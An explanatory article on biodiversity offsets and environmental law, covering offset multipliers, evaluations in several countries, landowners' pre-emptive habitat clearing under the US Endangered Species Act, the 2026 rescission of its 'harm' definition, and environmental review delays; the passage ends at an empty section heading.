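Hands-on restoration has brought some species back from very low numbers. Many governments therefore let builders offset damage to habitat, as the last step of the mitigation hierarchy. At least 42 countries require such offsets for some kinds of project, according to the OECD's *Biodiversity offsets*. The roughly 13,000 known offset projects worldwide cover about as much land as Bangladesh.

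### How much land makes up for ten hectares?

An old marsh is worth more to wildlife than a drained field of the same size, so the better schemes multiply area by a quality score between 0 and 1. If a project destroys 10 hectares of marsh with a quality score of 0.8, the loss is 10 × 0.8 = 8 units.

The builder finds some drained farmland with a quality of 0.2, which restoration could raise to 0.7. Each hectare would gain 0.5 units, so 16 hectares would be enough if restoration always worked immediately. If it succeeds only half the time, the expected gain falls to 0.25 units per hectare, and the builder needs 32 hectares.

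The new marsh also takes 20 years to mature. Ecologists use discounting, a method from finance that counts a later gain as worth less than the same gain today. At 3% a year, a unit that arrives in 20 years counts as 1/1.03²⁰, or about 0.55 of a unit now. Each restored hectare is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.14 units, so the builder must restore about 58 hectares. The ratio of land restored to land destroyed is called the multiplier, and here it is almost six to one.

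The gain must also be additional. If 40% of it would have happened anyway, perhaps because the farmer already planned to block the drains, only 60% counts, and the builder now needs about 96 hectares.

The builder pays for the land, so it has a reason to prefer optimistic estimates. If its consultant assumes that restoration works nine times in ten and takes five years, the 58 hectares shrink to 21. Nobody will know whether the consultant was right until long after the original marsh has gone.

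The formula also deals only with averages. Buying extra land helps if some sites fail while others succeed, but if a drought ruins them all, 96 hectares may produce no more than 16. A discount rate also doesn't help a frog population that can't survive 20 years without a pond. In *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, a review of the field, Maron, von Hase and colleagues (2025) argue that where nobody knows how to restore a rare habitat, the builder should avoid harming it.

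### Who does the restoring?

The builder can do the work itself and stay responsible for the result. Or it can buy units from a mitigation bank, which is a business or public body that restores a large site and sells the gains to several builders. The bank then takes over the legal responsibility. The builder may also be able to pay into a fund, leaving a government agency or charity to look for suitable projects later.

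American wetland rules give first preference to banks, then to funds, then to the builder's own work. A bank can restore a marsh before anyone drains the one it replaces, which removes much of the risk and delay. If the farmland in the example had already reached a quality of 0.7, 16 hectares would have been enough.

With a fund, the damage usually comes first and the search for land afterwards. The state auditor of New South Wales warned about this in *Effectiveness of the Biodiversity Offsets Scheme* (2022). Builders were paying the state's fund to take over their obligations, but the market had too few of the units the fund would need to buy.

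Buyers in offset markets also have no reason to demand good restoration, because a developer who buys wetland units needs only the permit that comes with them. The seller wants to restore the marsh as cheaply as possible, and the animals that need the marsh can't complain. Only the regulator has a reason to check the work, and it may have few staff and face pressure from a government that wants more houses built.

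### What the evaluations found

Zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019) searched 15,715 articles for measured results of biodiversity offsets and found only 32 usable reports. Their review, *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under “no net loss” policies*, covers more than 300,000 hectares of offsets in five countries, about 2% of the known total area.

The reports contained 48 assessments of a policy or an individual offset. In 17, the policy or offset achieved no net loss, in 15 it did not, and in eight it did on some measures but not others. The other eight assessments measured only whether builders had met their permit conditions, which may not require them to replace everything they destroyed. Ten studies reported how often offsets met such conditions, with rates from 4% to 75%.

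All but one of the successes involved wetlands or wetland species. None involved forests, where about two-thirds of the world's offsets are, although only four studies had examined forest offsets. Wetlands tend to recover faster than many other habitats. But the seven wider offset programmes that succeeded had all measured success by area alone. In the example above, a builder who restored 10 hectares to replace 10 would meet that standard even though the restoration replaced only about 1.4 of the 8 lost units.

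Bigger offsets seemed to do better. Seven of 11 restoration or creation projects with a multiplier above one met all their goals, compared with two of 12 with a lower multiplier. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers multiplied any per-area measure, such as the number of insects per square metre, by the relative size of the site. A large offset could therefore score well even if its habitat was poor.

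Still, creating much more habitat than was destroyed helped in at least one well-monitored case. Builders at Sydney's Olympic Park destroyed about a third of a hectare of habitat used by the threatened green and golden bell frog, and created 6.5 hectares to replace it. Evan Pickett and colleagues reported in 2013 that the frog population had no net loss, and credited the 19-to-1 ratio and intensive monitoring.

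Nest boxes beside the Hume Highway in New South Wales were much less successful. They were meant to offset the felling of old trees to widen the road. Hollows in those trees had sheltered superb parrots and squirrel gliders, which are small marsupials. David Lindenmayer and colleagues checked the boxes for *The Anatomy of a Failed Offset* (2017) and found that the threatened species they were meant for rarely used them. The review gives the average age of the boxes as only 18 months, so more animals might have moved in later. But a eucalypt can take more than a century to form a large hollow, and a wooden box rots long before that, so someone would have to keep replacing the boxes for generations.

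### Half a century of American wetlands

The United States has the longest record of such compensation, through its Clean Water Act permits. A National Research Council panel concluded in *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001) that the permit programme was not meeting the goal of no net loss of wetland functions, such as storing floodwater and supporting wildlife.

One reason was that officials often didn't check. For *Wetlands Protection* (2005), the Government Accountability Office looked at 89 permit files in which the Army Corps of Engineers had required the builder to send monitoring reports. Only 21 files showed that the Corps had received any. In 2008 the government set common standards for builders, banks and funds, which Maron and colleagues consider an important improvement.

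More recent work suggests that the rules do create wetlands. Inkinen, Coria and colleagues estimated in *Using Markets for Environmental Offsetting* (2022) that most of the wetland area gained through banks would probably not exist otherwise. The gains still fell short of the losses by an average of 1,600 acres a year, and the researchers couldn't assess the quality of the new wetlands.

The shortfall is probably worse once quality is counted. David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues compared 621 restored or created wetlands around the world with natural ones in *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (2012). Even a century after the work, measures of plant and animal life were about a quarter lower on average in the restored wetlands, so a country could replace every acre it destroyed and still lose wildlife.

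Offsets also can't make up for damage that the law doesn't cover. In Florida, mitigation banks restored about 58,600 hectares of wetland between 2001 and 2011, but the state still lost 5,600 hectares a year overall, possibly because many of its wetlands fell outside the Clean Water Act. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court further narrowed the act's coverage of wetlands to those with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. Oregon's Willamette Valley, by contrast, has had no net loss of wetland area since about 1990, though other conservation policies may have helped.

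### Credit for trees that nobody was going to cut

In many offsets, the builder pays to protect an existing forest without restoring anything, and claims credit for the "averted loss", meaning the trees that someone would otherwise have cut down. The size of the credit depends on the baseline, which is an estimate of how much forest would have been lost without the protection.

Suppose the builder who owes 8 units finds a forest of quality 0.8 whose owner will promise never to clear it. If people would otherwise have cleared 1% of the forest each year, about 18% would be gone after 20 years, and protecting 55 hectares earns the 8 units. If they would have cleared only 0.1% a year, the builder needs to protect about 505 hectares. The forest looks the same in both cases, so a builder can cut the area it must protect by about nine-tenths by persuading officials that the higher rate is the right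 one.

Maron and colleagues also point out that protecting the forest may achieve nothing if the owner would have needed to provide an offset before clearing it, because the lost trees would have been replaced anyway.

Both main Australian evaluations suggest that officials gave too much credit for offsets. Over ten years, New South Wales approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation and secured 83,459 hectares of offsets, nearly four times as much. Philip Gibbons and colleagues estimated in *Outcomes from 10 Years of Biodiversity Offsetting* (2018) that the gains in area would take 146 years to match the losses. Most of the offsets protected existing vegetation, and landowners would probably have cleared very little of it anyway.

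*Evaluating the Impact of Biodiversity Offsetting on Native Vegetation* (2023), also led by zu Ermgassen, examined offsets in the neighbouring state of Victoria. These included 2,702 hectares that were already almost fully wooded and 501 hectares where trees could grow back. The study first compared the offset sites with land that had similar soil, climate and other physical features. Protecting existing woodland made no detectable difference between 2008 and 2018, while the regrowth sites gained 138 to 180 hectares more tree cover than the comparison land.

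However, owners who volunteer for an offset scheme may already look after their land differently. The researchers therefore also compared the offset sites with land whose owners joined the scheme later. The gain fell to between 19 and 97 hectares, and it disappeared when they removed one unusual property. Much of the regrowth would apparently have happened without the scheme. In the worked example, assuming that 40% of the gain would have happened anyway raised the land needed from 58 to 96 hectares. In Victoria, the share may have been higher than 40%.

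Averted loss can work where the protected forest would otherwise have been cleared. The Ambatovy nickel and cobalt mine in eastern Madagascar cleared about 2,000 hectares of forest, and the company paid to slow clearance by small farmers in other forests. Katie Devenish and colleagues compared those forests with similar unprotected ones in *On Track to Achieve No Net Loss of Forest at Madagascar's Biggest Mine* (2022). They estimated that by the end of 2021 the offsets would have prevented as much deforestation as the mine had caused. They also ran 116 other versions of their model to test how much the result depended on their assumptions.

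This is probably the best evidence that a large offset can succeed, but the success was limited. Maron and colleagues explain that it was possible only because people were clearing the region's forests so quickly. "No net loss" meant that the forest shrank about as much as it would have without the mine. Nobody could tell whether the offsets had made up for the harm to the area's many endemic species. The offsets also harmed poor farmers. Cécile Bidaud and colleagues found in *The Sweet and the Bitter* (2017) that villagers lost access to land, and that the help they received often didn't make up for the loss or reach those who had lost most.

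### England's ten per cent

England compares a site with its condition before the project, which avoids the argument over what would have happened without it. Since early 2024, under a rule called biodiversity net gain, most builders have had to show that they will leave habitats with a biodiversity value at least 10% higher than before. The builder in the worked example would have to provide 8.8 units instead of 8, and a promise not to damage another marsh wouldn't count toward them. Maron and colleagues say that English officials adopted this fixed baseline because they had seen averted-loss offsets fail in Australia.

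The government's formula is based on a habitat's size, type, condition and location, how difficult it is to create, and how long that takes. Builders are expected to improve the site itself first, then land elsewhere, and to buy government credits only as a last resort. Somebody must maintain the gains for at least 30 years, although the houses may stand for much longer. The 10% target does not apply to ancient woodland or other habitats that cannot be replaced.

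Some English councils introduced similar rules early, and zu Ermgassen's team studied them in *Exploring the Ecological Outcomes of Mandatory Biodiversity Net Gain* (2021). Developers planned to reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34% and promised smaller areas of better habitat in return. Nearly all the promised gains were inside the developments.

Such a promise is hard to keep on a new housing estate, where residents walk dogs through the wildflower meadow and the council may never inspect it. For *Lost Nature* (2024), Kiera Chapman and colleagues visited 42 new estates and found only about half of the wildlife features developers had promised. Those promises mostly predate the national rule, which has stronger legal backing, but the same councils have to enforce it.

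The government is extending the rule to larger projects and removing it from smaller ones. Developers of nationally significant infrastructure, such as power stations and major roads, must meet the 10% target in applications made since 2 November 2026, according to the environment department Defra's guidance, *Biodiversity net gain* (2026). Sites under 0.2 hectares have been exempt since 6 August, as FarmingUK's *Smaller farm buildings to escape mandatory BNG assessments* (2026) reported. In the October budget, ministers announced another exemption, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares.

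In *Small sites, big losses*, the campaign group Bristol Tree Forum (2026) analysed 505 developers' plans and estimated that the 0.2-hectare exemption removes about half of all sites from the rule. It removes a much smaller share of the land, because these are the smallest sites. The bird charity RSPB objects more strongly to the housing exemption, because it applies regardless of how much wildlife a site holds. RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) gives the example of Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery now home to 3,200 species. The charity also says that builders already claimed exemptions in about 86% of planning applications in the rule's first year.

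Supporters of the exemptions point to the shortage of homes. *Biodiversity rule changes could unlock London homes, think tank says* (Eichler, 2026) reports a think tank's claim that dropping the rule for previously developed land in London could allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. Even if that number is too high, surveying a paved yard costs money and is unlikely to save much wildlife. A better exemption would depend on what lives on the site, though someone would have to check the site first.

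Councils may also have less freedom to ask for more than 10%. National planning policy published in August 2026 told them not to set higher targets in their local plans. The conservation group Lifescape threatened to sue, and said in November that the government had confirmed councils' legal powers had not changed.

### Australia tries again

Australia's national environmental law has long allowed offsets. The official Samuel Review of that law found that builders often used offsets without first properly trying to avoid harm. According to the government's *Draft Offset Standard policy paper*, the review also found that monitoring was weak and that some offsets produced a net loss or never appeared.

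Parliament responded with the Environment Protection Reform Act 2025. *EPBC Act Reforms*, by the law firm MinterEllison, lists three tests a project must now pass. It must not cause "unacceptable impacts", which a builder generally can't make up for with an offset. It must comply with new national standards. And the builder must more than make up for any significant harm that remains.

The standard for offsets took effect on 22 August 2026, but it did not apply to decisions on individual projects until the new tests began. Allens' *Federal environmental reform* says the tests would begin by 1 December. The governing party's summary, *First National Environmental Standards set amid ongoing EPBC reform*, says that offsets must be feasible, measurable and additional, and must "protect or restore" the same kind of environmental value that the project harmed. If officials give credit for protection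 alone, they will still have to estimate how much clearing that protection prevents.

The act also lets some builders pay a "restoration contribution" instead of arranging an offset. An official called the Restoration Contributions Holder then spends the money on restoration. The environment department (DCCEEW) says in its *Restoration Contributions Calculator methodology* that this will reduce paperwork and allow larger, better-planned projects. Larger projects could be an advantage, since one big wetland may support more wildlife than 20 scattered ponds.

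*Payments to destroy* (2025), by the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that little in the bill would stop builders from paying by default, that the official had too much discretion over the money, and that long delays could make the damage worse. If the charge is too low, the government must either restore less than the builder destroyed or make taxpayers cover the difference. In October 2026, the department was still consulting on how to calculate the charge.

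Builders may also find few offsets to buy. At the end of October, Australia's national market for nature restoration had four registered projects covering 2,656 hectares, according to Xinhua's *Australia launches new biodiversity restoration method to expand nature repair market* (2026). The government has added a second type of project, and builders will be able to use some projects of this type as offsets.

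Ministers can also approve a project that doesn't meet these requirements if it is in the national interest, though Hall & Wilcox's *EPBC Act reform* notes that fossil fuel projects can't use this exception.

### Do offsets encourage damage?

Critics call offsets a "licence to trash" because an official who would once have refused a project may approve it if the builder offers to plant a wood elsewhere. The Samuel Review's findings support this criticism, and Maron and colleagues cite research showing that offsets give developers and planners more to negotiate over.

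On the other hand, an offset puts a price on damage that used to be free. If restored land costs $20,000 a hectare, the 96 hectares in the worked example cost about $1.9 million, which gives the builder a good reason to move its road away from the marsh. Sean Pascoe and colleagues tested this in *Offset Payments Can Reduce Environmental Impacts of Urban Development* (2019). People planned a development using software that showed the offset cost of each layout, and their final plans did much less damage than their first ones. Real developers may revise their plans in the same way before they file an application.

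Neither the New South Wales study nor one in Florida found that the overall rate of damage changed when offsetting began. That is some evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, but the two effects could also have cancelled out.

The price probably decides which effect is stronger. If officials ignore failure, delay and additionality, the same builder needs only 16 hectares and pays $320,000. An inflated baseline also lowers the price. A cheaper offset replaces less of the marsh animals' habitat and gives the builder less reason to spare it. Governments could tax the damage instead, but Maron and colleagues expect builders to fight a tax high enough to deter them, as they have fought strict offset rules.

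Maron and colleagues also think that offsets look worse than other conservation tools partly because their goals are clear. Anyone can check whether a gain equals a loss, but few governments say how much forest a new national park should save. When researchers have measured how much protection saves, the effects have often been modest. Protected areas in Costa Rica, for example, prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land over 37 years. In one large analysis, conservation work improved outcomes in about two-thirds of cases.

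This is a fair defence of measurable goals, which also make it possible to find and correct mistakes. But failures can be found only if somebody collects the data. The Victorian researchers had to work out the offsets' effect years later from vegetation maps, and even then they couldn't tell whether the policy had reached its goal. A failed offset also does more harm than failure elsewhere in conservation. A national park that saves less forest than planned has still saved some, but when an offset fails, the builder has already drained a marsh that officials might otherwise have protected.

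## How do landowners and builders avoid the rules?

A builder who has to offset damage can save money by exaggerating what would have happened anyway. A private landowner facing the Endangered Species Act could more simply make sure that no protected animal ever moved in. Until September 2026, federal rules counted habitat damage as prohibited "take" if it actually killed or injured listed animals. The rules didn't cover suitable land where none of those animals lived, so an owner could legally clear it and had a good reason to do so before any arrived.

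### Felling the trees before the birds come

In early 2006 the Fish and Wildlife Service released a map showing where red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines, lived around Boiling Spring Lakes, a small town in North Carolina, and said it would look for more habitat. Jonathan Adler, a law professor and critic of the Endangered Species Act, describes in *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2008) how residents lined up to hire anyone with a chainsaw. The town issued 368 logging permits in eight months but few building permits, so most owners were apparently not clearing the land to build on it.

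Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, worked out when felling trees early pays. Let p be the chance that woodpeckers move in, d the chance that officials then find them, L the income the owner would lose as a result, and C the cost of felling before the best time. An owner who cares only about money fells early if p × d × L is greater than C. Estimates of the timber income lost to one colony (a family group of woodpeckers) ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. If L is $100,000, p is 20% and d is 50%, the expected loss from waiting is $10,000, so the owner fells early if C is less than $10,000.

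An owner who wants only timber does best by felling southern pines at 30 to 35 years old, when they are still too young for red-cockaded woodpeckers to nest in. Owners with older trees had often kept them for hunting or because they liked them, and could make money by felling them. The Endangered Species Act therefore gave the owners who had kept the woodpeckers' habitat a reason to cut it down.

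To test this, the two economists used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, all possible woodpecker habitat. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners felled the trees on about a third of the plots between visits. The economists counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They also allowed for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

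An owner with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44% chance of felling a 50-year-old stand. With 171 colonies, the average for the part of the state with the most birds, the chance was 51%. Going from a few colonies to 171 also lowered the average age at felling by about three years.

A few owners probably made large changes while most made none. In 1991 officials stopped one owner, Ben Cone, from felling trees on 1,500 of his 7,200 acres because 12 colonies lived there. He responded by clear-cutting possible habitat elsewhere on his land and felling his pines at 40 years old instead of 80 (Lueck and Michael 2004, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*).

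The 2003 study estimated that early felling removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of habitat across the state in about six years. That land could have supported 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions, in a state with about 1,000.

This evidence is good but indirect. The plots with the most birds nearby were in one region, the Sandhills, and the economists had no data on how far each plot was from a sawmill, so some other local reason for felling might explain part of the difference. The number of colonies within five miles also had no statistically significant effect, although the nearest birds should worry an owner most. The economists suggest that some of those owners already had woodpeckers and could not legally fell their trees. Using different data, Zhang also found in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely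 to fell trees, and more likely to clear-cut.

### Building early near Tucson

*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006), by John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood, studies builders on the desert edge of Tucson, Arizona, where the city was expanding and the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl lived. The government listed the owl as endangered and published a map of its proposed critical habitat months before restrictions followed, so landowners had time to react.

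The economists compared land inside the proposed habitat with similar land outside it. Owners of land inside the habitat developed it about a year earlier on average. Undeveloped land inside the habitat also lost value compared with other land, which suggests that buyers expected restrictions.

Officials had not drawn the map at random, though. If it included the fastest-growing side of the city, builders might have hurried to build there even without the owl, and comparing similar plots only partly solves that problem. Building a year early also does less harm if the owner would have built anyway, because the owls then lose only one year on that land. Adler argues that land can still be saved until someone builds on it, so faster building probably means more building in the end.

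### Not looking

An owner can also avoid finding out what lives on the land. The act doesn't require private owners to search for listed species, and the penalties are heavier for people who knowingly break it.

Amara Brook, Michaela Zint and Raymond De Young surveyed landowners in Colorado and Wyoming for *Landowners' Responses to an Endangered Species Act Listing* (2003), after the government listed Preble's meadow jumping mouse. Many owners refused to let biologists look for the mouse, which made it harder for officials to know how much help it needed. Some owners had improved its habitat, but others had made their land less suitable, and the researchers thought the two effects cancelled out. The net effect could be worse, since people may not admit to harming a protected animal.

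A few owners go further and kill the animals, a practice known as "shoot, shovel and shut up". In 1987 a court found a Florida development company guilty of killing two woodpeckers and of felling and burying 200 of their nest trees to make way for 4,500 homes. Nobody knows how many similar cases go undetected.

### Splitting the project and lowering the baseline

Builders can try to avoid an environmental review by dividing a project into smaller ones. Suppose a government requires an assessment for any new main road of ten kilometres or more. A builder who wants to build twelve kilometres could apply for three roads of four kilometres each and avoid the assessment.

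In 2008, the European Court of Justice ruled that authorities can't escape the environmental assessment directive by dividing one project into several, as Madrid had done with the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road. In 1999, the court had ruled against Ireland for using size alone to decide which peat diggings needed an assessment. No peat project there had ever had one, although small diggings were steadily destroying valuable bogs.

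American law sometimes treats one large project as many small ones. The Army Corps of Engineers has a general permit for pipelines that destroy no more than half an acre of stream or wetland at each crossing. The Flanagan South oil pipeline runs nearly 600 miles from Illinois to Oklahoma and crosses almost 2,000 streams and wetlands. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the government did not have to study the whole pipeline under NEPA.

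Where a rule compares a site before and after building, a developer can benefit by damaging the site before it is assessed. Under England's biodiversity net gain rule, someone who cleared a meadow before the wildlife survey would have less habitat to replace. Parliament expected this, so if anyone degraded a site without planning permission after 30 January 2020, the developer must use its earlier condition as the baseline. This is a sensible fix, as long as an old survey or aerial photograph shows that condition. The US Endangered Species Act had nothing similar for private land, so a forest owner who felled trees early enough avoided the restrictions.

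### Permits and promises

Congress tried to make the act easier for landowners in 1982 by creating incidental take permits, which let them harm some listed animals in the course of lawful work such as building houses. To get one, an owner writes a habitat conservation plan, which estimates the harm, considers alternatives, and explains how the owner will reduce the harm, make up for the rest and pay for these measures. The wildlife agency may approve the plan only if the harm won't jeopardise the species. Congress modelled the permits on an agreement at San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, where developers had agreed to leave most of a rare butterfly's habitat alone in return for permission to build on the rest.

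Few owners applied at first, partly because officials could later ask for more. In 1994 the Clinton administration therefore promised "no surprises". As long as an owner kept to the plan, the government would not demand more land, water or money if the species did worse than expected. The agencies had approved 14 plans by 1992 and more than 200 by the late 1990s.

Habitat conservation plans seem to have helped species. In *Endangered Species Conservation on Private Land* (2012), Christian Langpap and Joe Kerkvliet found that species with plans tended to do better than comparable species without them, though they had to rely on the government's patchy data on species' trends. In *Using Science in Habitat Conservation Plans* (1999), Peter Kareiva and colleagues examined 43 plans and found that many lacked basic facts about the species and good arrangements for monitoring.

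Critics think those gaps make fixed promises dangerous. A plan can run for 50 years or more, and in that time a disease, a drought or a better survey may show that the owner agreed to protect the wrong land. Gary Meffe and other conservation biologists told Congress in 1996 that surprises in nature would continue regardless of the policy.

The government can still pay for extra protection and, in extreme cases, revoke a permit that would jeopardise a species. But most listed species get so little money that officials will rarely be able to afford to correct a mistake. The best defence of the promise is that many owners would not have signed without it, and some might have cleared the land instead, which could be worse than a flawed plan.

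Safe harbor agreements, which began in the North Carolina Sandhills in 1995, deal more directly with landowners' fear of new protected animals arriving. An owner with two colonies of woodpeckers, for example, agrees to protect those two and look after the forest. If five colonies live there ten years later, the owner may fell the trees used by the extra three. The extra birds have no lasting protection, but an owner who signs no longer has a reason to keep them out.

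In their 2004 paper, Lueck and Michael found little sign that owners were still cutting trees early between 1993 and 1997. By then officials had halved the amount of old forest an owner had to keep for each colony, and had begun to offer safe harbor agreements and more conservation plans. One would expect this result if these remedies worked.

However, the later data excluded forestry companies. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, had found that companies responded to the woodpecker risk and other private owners did not. The later results may therefore show no early felling partly because the sample no longer included the companies.

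The number of woodpecker colonies rose from about 4,700 in 1995 to about 7,800 by 2024, when the government moved the species from "endangered" to the less serious category of "threatened". Most of the birds live on public land, where managers burn the undergrowth and install artificial nest holes, so agreements with private owners probably explain only a small part of the increase.

### What counts as harm

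The woodpecker permits and agreements depended on the meaning of "harm". The act lists it among ten verbs that count as take, along with "hunt" and "trap", but doesn't define it. The Fish and Wildlife Service defined it in 1975 and narrowed the definition in 1981. From then on, harm included significant damage to habitat that actually killed or injured wildlife by impairing essential behaviour such as breeding, feeding or sheltering.

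The timber industry challenged the definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995) and lost six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens held that the ordinary meaning of "harm" includes habitat damage that injures or kills animals. He relied partly on the dictionary, as Stevenson (2026) recounts in *Trump admin narrows Endangered Species Act protections*. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, argued that the other nine verbs describe things people deliberately do to a particular animal, so "harm" should too. In his view, Congress had meant to protect habitat on private land mainly by buying it.

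The Trump administration has adopted Scalia's reading. The two wildlife agencies withdrew the definition from 14 September 2026 and did not replace it (Federal Register, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act*, 2026). They cited *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and concluded that they should therefore apply the law's single best meaning. They said that federal agencies' duties, land purchases and voluntary agreements would still protect habitat. They estimated savings of $361 million to $521 million a year from conservation plans that owners would no longer need or could simplify.

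It is less clear what remains illegal. ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026) described the rule as allowing development as long as the animals themselves are not killed or injured, and parts of the rule read that way. But Fortozo's *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* (2026) reports a narrower reading of take in a memo that Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, sent to staff on 14 September. According to the memo, injuring an animal, however seriously, counts as take only if the person directly intended to harm it. A logger who fells a tree full of nestlings only for the timber would then seem to break no federal rule on take.

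Conservation groups object that destroying habitat is the main way people endanger species (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat*). The legal dispute is about what *Loper Bright* changed. In *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026), lawyers critical of the rule argue that *Sweet Home* contained its own thorough analysis, and that *Loper Bright* made interpretation the courts' job. The chief justice wrote in *Loper Bright* that the decision did not call earlier rulings of this kind into question. Jeffrey McCoy of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, thinks agencies may revisit old definitions, but he places this one in a "middle ground".

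Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority in 1995 but wrote that nothing in the decision stopped the service from narrowing its definition of "harm" later, which helps the agencies' case. However, her point implies that the agencies had a choice. They skipped a full environmental study of the withdrawal partly on the ground that the law left them no choice, though they also claimed a categorical exclusion. *Interior rescinds ESA 'harm' definition* (Fortozo, 2026) reports that one of the lawsuits attacks that reasoning.

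Environmental groups sued in California and Washington State on 14 July, the day the rule was published, and a coalition of 21 attorneys general has also sued. On 7 October the Justice Department asked federal courts in California and South Carolina to rule for the government quickly and without a trial in four cases, the first of the challenges to reach that stage.

### Does the incentive disappear with the rule?

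In Lueck and Michael's formula, withdrawing the definition reduces L, the income an owner loses when officials find a protected animal. An owner who can legally fell the trees after woodpeckers arrive has no need to fell them beforehand. Without the definition, the residents of Boiling Spring Lakes might have kept their pines. The old rule's critics are right on this point, and some animals could benefit.

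But the change also frees owners who already have the animals. The 2003 study could estimate how much habitat early felling removed, but not how much the act saved by stopping owners with woodpeckers from felling. As a rough comparison, early felling in the Sandhills removed enough habitat for at most 21 to 67 colonies, while about 84 colonies lived on private land under the act's protection. The rule probably saved more habitat than it led owners to remove if most owners with colonies would otherwise have felled their trees, but it may have done more harm than good if few would have.

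Owners' decisions also depend heavily on how long they expect the change to last. The word "harm" is still in the act, and the National Law Review notes that private citizens can still sue over take. A court or a later administration might restore the old reading, and an owner who expects that has an unusually good reason to clear land now, while the risk is low. Something similar happened in North Carolina in 1999, after state officials proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Lueck and Michael report that within a few months landowners drained 15 to 20 times their usual annual amount.

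The withdrawal also makes the remedies less attractive, because few owners will sign a safe harbor agreement to escape a restriction that no longer applies to them. Existing permits remain valid, but the agencies accept that some owners may give them up to avoid paying for further mitigation. Commenters said investors had already spent about $483 million on habitat for such permits, and the proposal had put off another $300 million. The agencies replied that income from an unlawful rule deserved little or no weight.

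The government could instead pay owners for each colony on their land, which would give them a reason to keep old trees with or without the rule. That would cost public money, and some of it would go to owners who would have kept their trees anyway.

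## What do the reviews cost, and whom do they delay?

Landowners who cut their trees early are trying to escape a burden that builders who obey the rules bear, mostly as delay. The Trump administration expects that reducing some of this delay will bring large gains, and projects $1.5 trillion in investment under the 2026 permitting act, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

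### Years and pages

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 full impact statements. The median time from the first formal notice to the final version fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. The share finished within two years rose from 24% to 41%.

Critics often quote an average of 4.5 years instead. That figure covers 2010 to 2018 and includes the time until the agency's decision, which typically comes about three months after the final statement. It is also a mean, so it is raised by a few very slow cases, such as the 15 statements that took between 13 and 14 years. The median is a better guide to the typical project, though the slow cases may matter more to someone waiting for a particular power line.

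In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish a full statement and one year for a shorter assessment, and let them extend both deadlines. These deadlines can't explain most of the improvement, because the median had already fallen to 2.5 years by 2021. The council thought it was too early to measure their effect, since many of the statements finished by 2024 were begun before the deadlines existed. The clock also starts only with the formal notice, so an agency can look faster by doing more of the work beforehand.

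Environmental impact statements have also grown much longer. State highway departments drafted 423 of them in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages, according to Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) put the average final statement at 661 pages and the median at 447. Appendices added another 1,042 pages on average. Federal regulations had long recommended 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. An agency could lose in court for leaving something out but hardly ever for including too much, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* gives the risk of lawsuits as a key reason for the growth.

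The 2023 law made the page limits binding. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the Clean Air Task Force, a climate group, compared energy projects before and after the change. The median full statement fell from 260 pages to 212, and 35% still exceeded 300. The report counted every 500 words as a page and left out maps and tables, so its figures aren't comparable with the council's. It also left out appendices, which the limits don't cover, so agencies may have moved some of the missing pages there.

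Few agencies record what the studies cost, but the Department of Energy did. Bennon and Wilson report that between 2003 and 2012 it spent an average of $5.8 million on a full statement and $110,000 on an assessment. For a large project, the delay probably costs more than the study, because construction prices rise and investors wait longer to get their money back.

### Waiting for something else

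A three-year review may delay a project by less than three years. The builder may spend part of that time raising money, changing the design or waiting for a permit under another law. The council's figures don't separate these causes of delay, and agencies rarely announced when they had paused a review.

Better clues come from agencies' own explanations for missing the new deadlines, collected in the council's *2025 Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025). The housing department listed several blocks of flats whose developers had taken six months or more to submit their final applications. The developer of one, Murray Station, took eight and a half months, while the active review took no more than six. The health department was waiting for grant recipients who didn't reply. Many Army Corps projects needed a state water permit or an endangered species consultation.

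Staff shortages are a recurring explanation for the delays. The Forest Service attributed one late project after another to too few people, too much work and high turnover. An airport runway in Washington State was waiting for the fisheries service, which had a backlog because one employee had retired. A solar project, by contrast, was late because of a pause that followed one of President Trump's executive orders.

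Agencies have a reason to blame applicants, and nobody checked these explanations. The list also provides little information about full statements, because hardly any that began after June 2023 could have missed a two-year deadline by June 2025. It includes only two, one on sunscreen ingredients and the other on a power line near McClellanville, South Carolina. The power line's review began in 2005 and went through several studies of possible routes, largely because the public objected to a line across the Santee Delta.

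### The case against review

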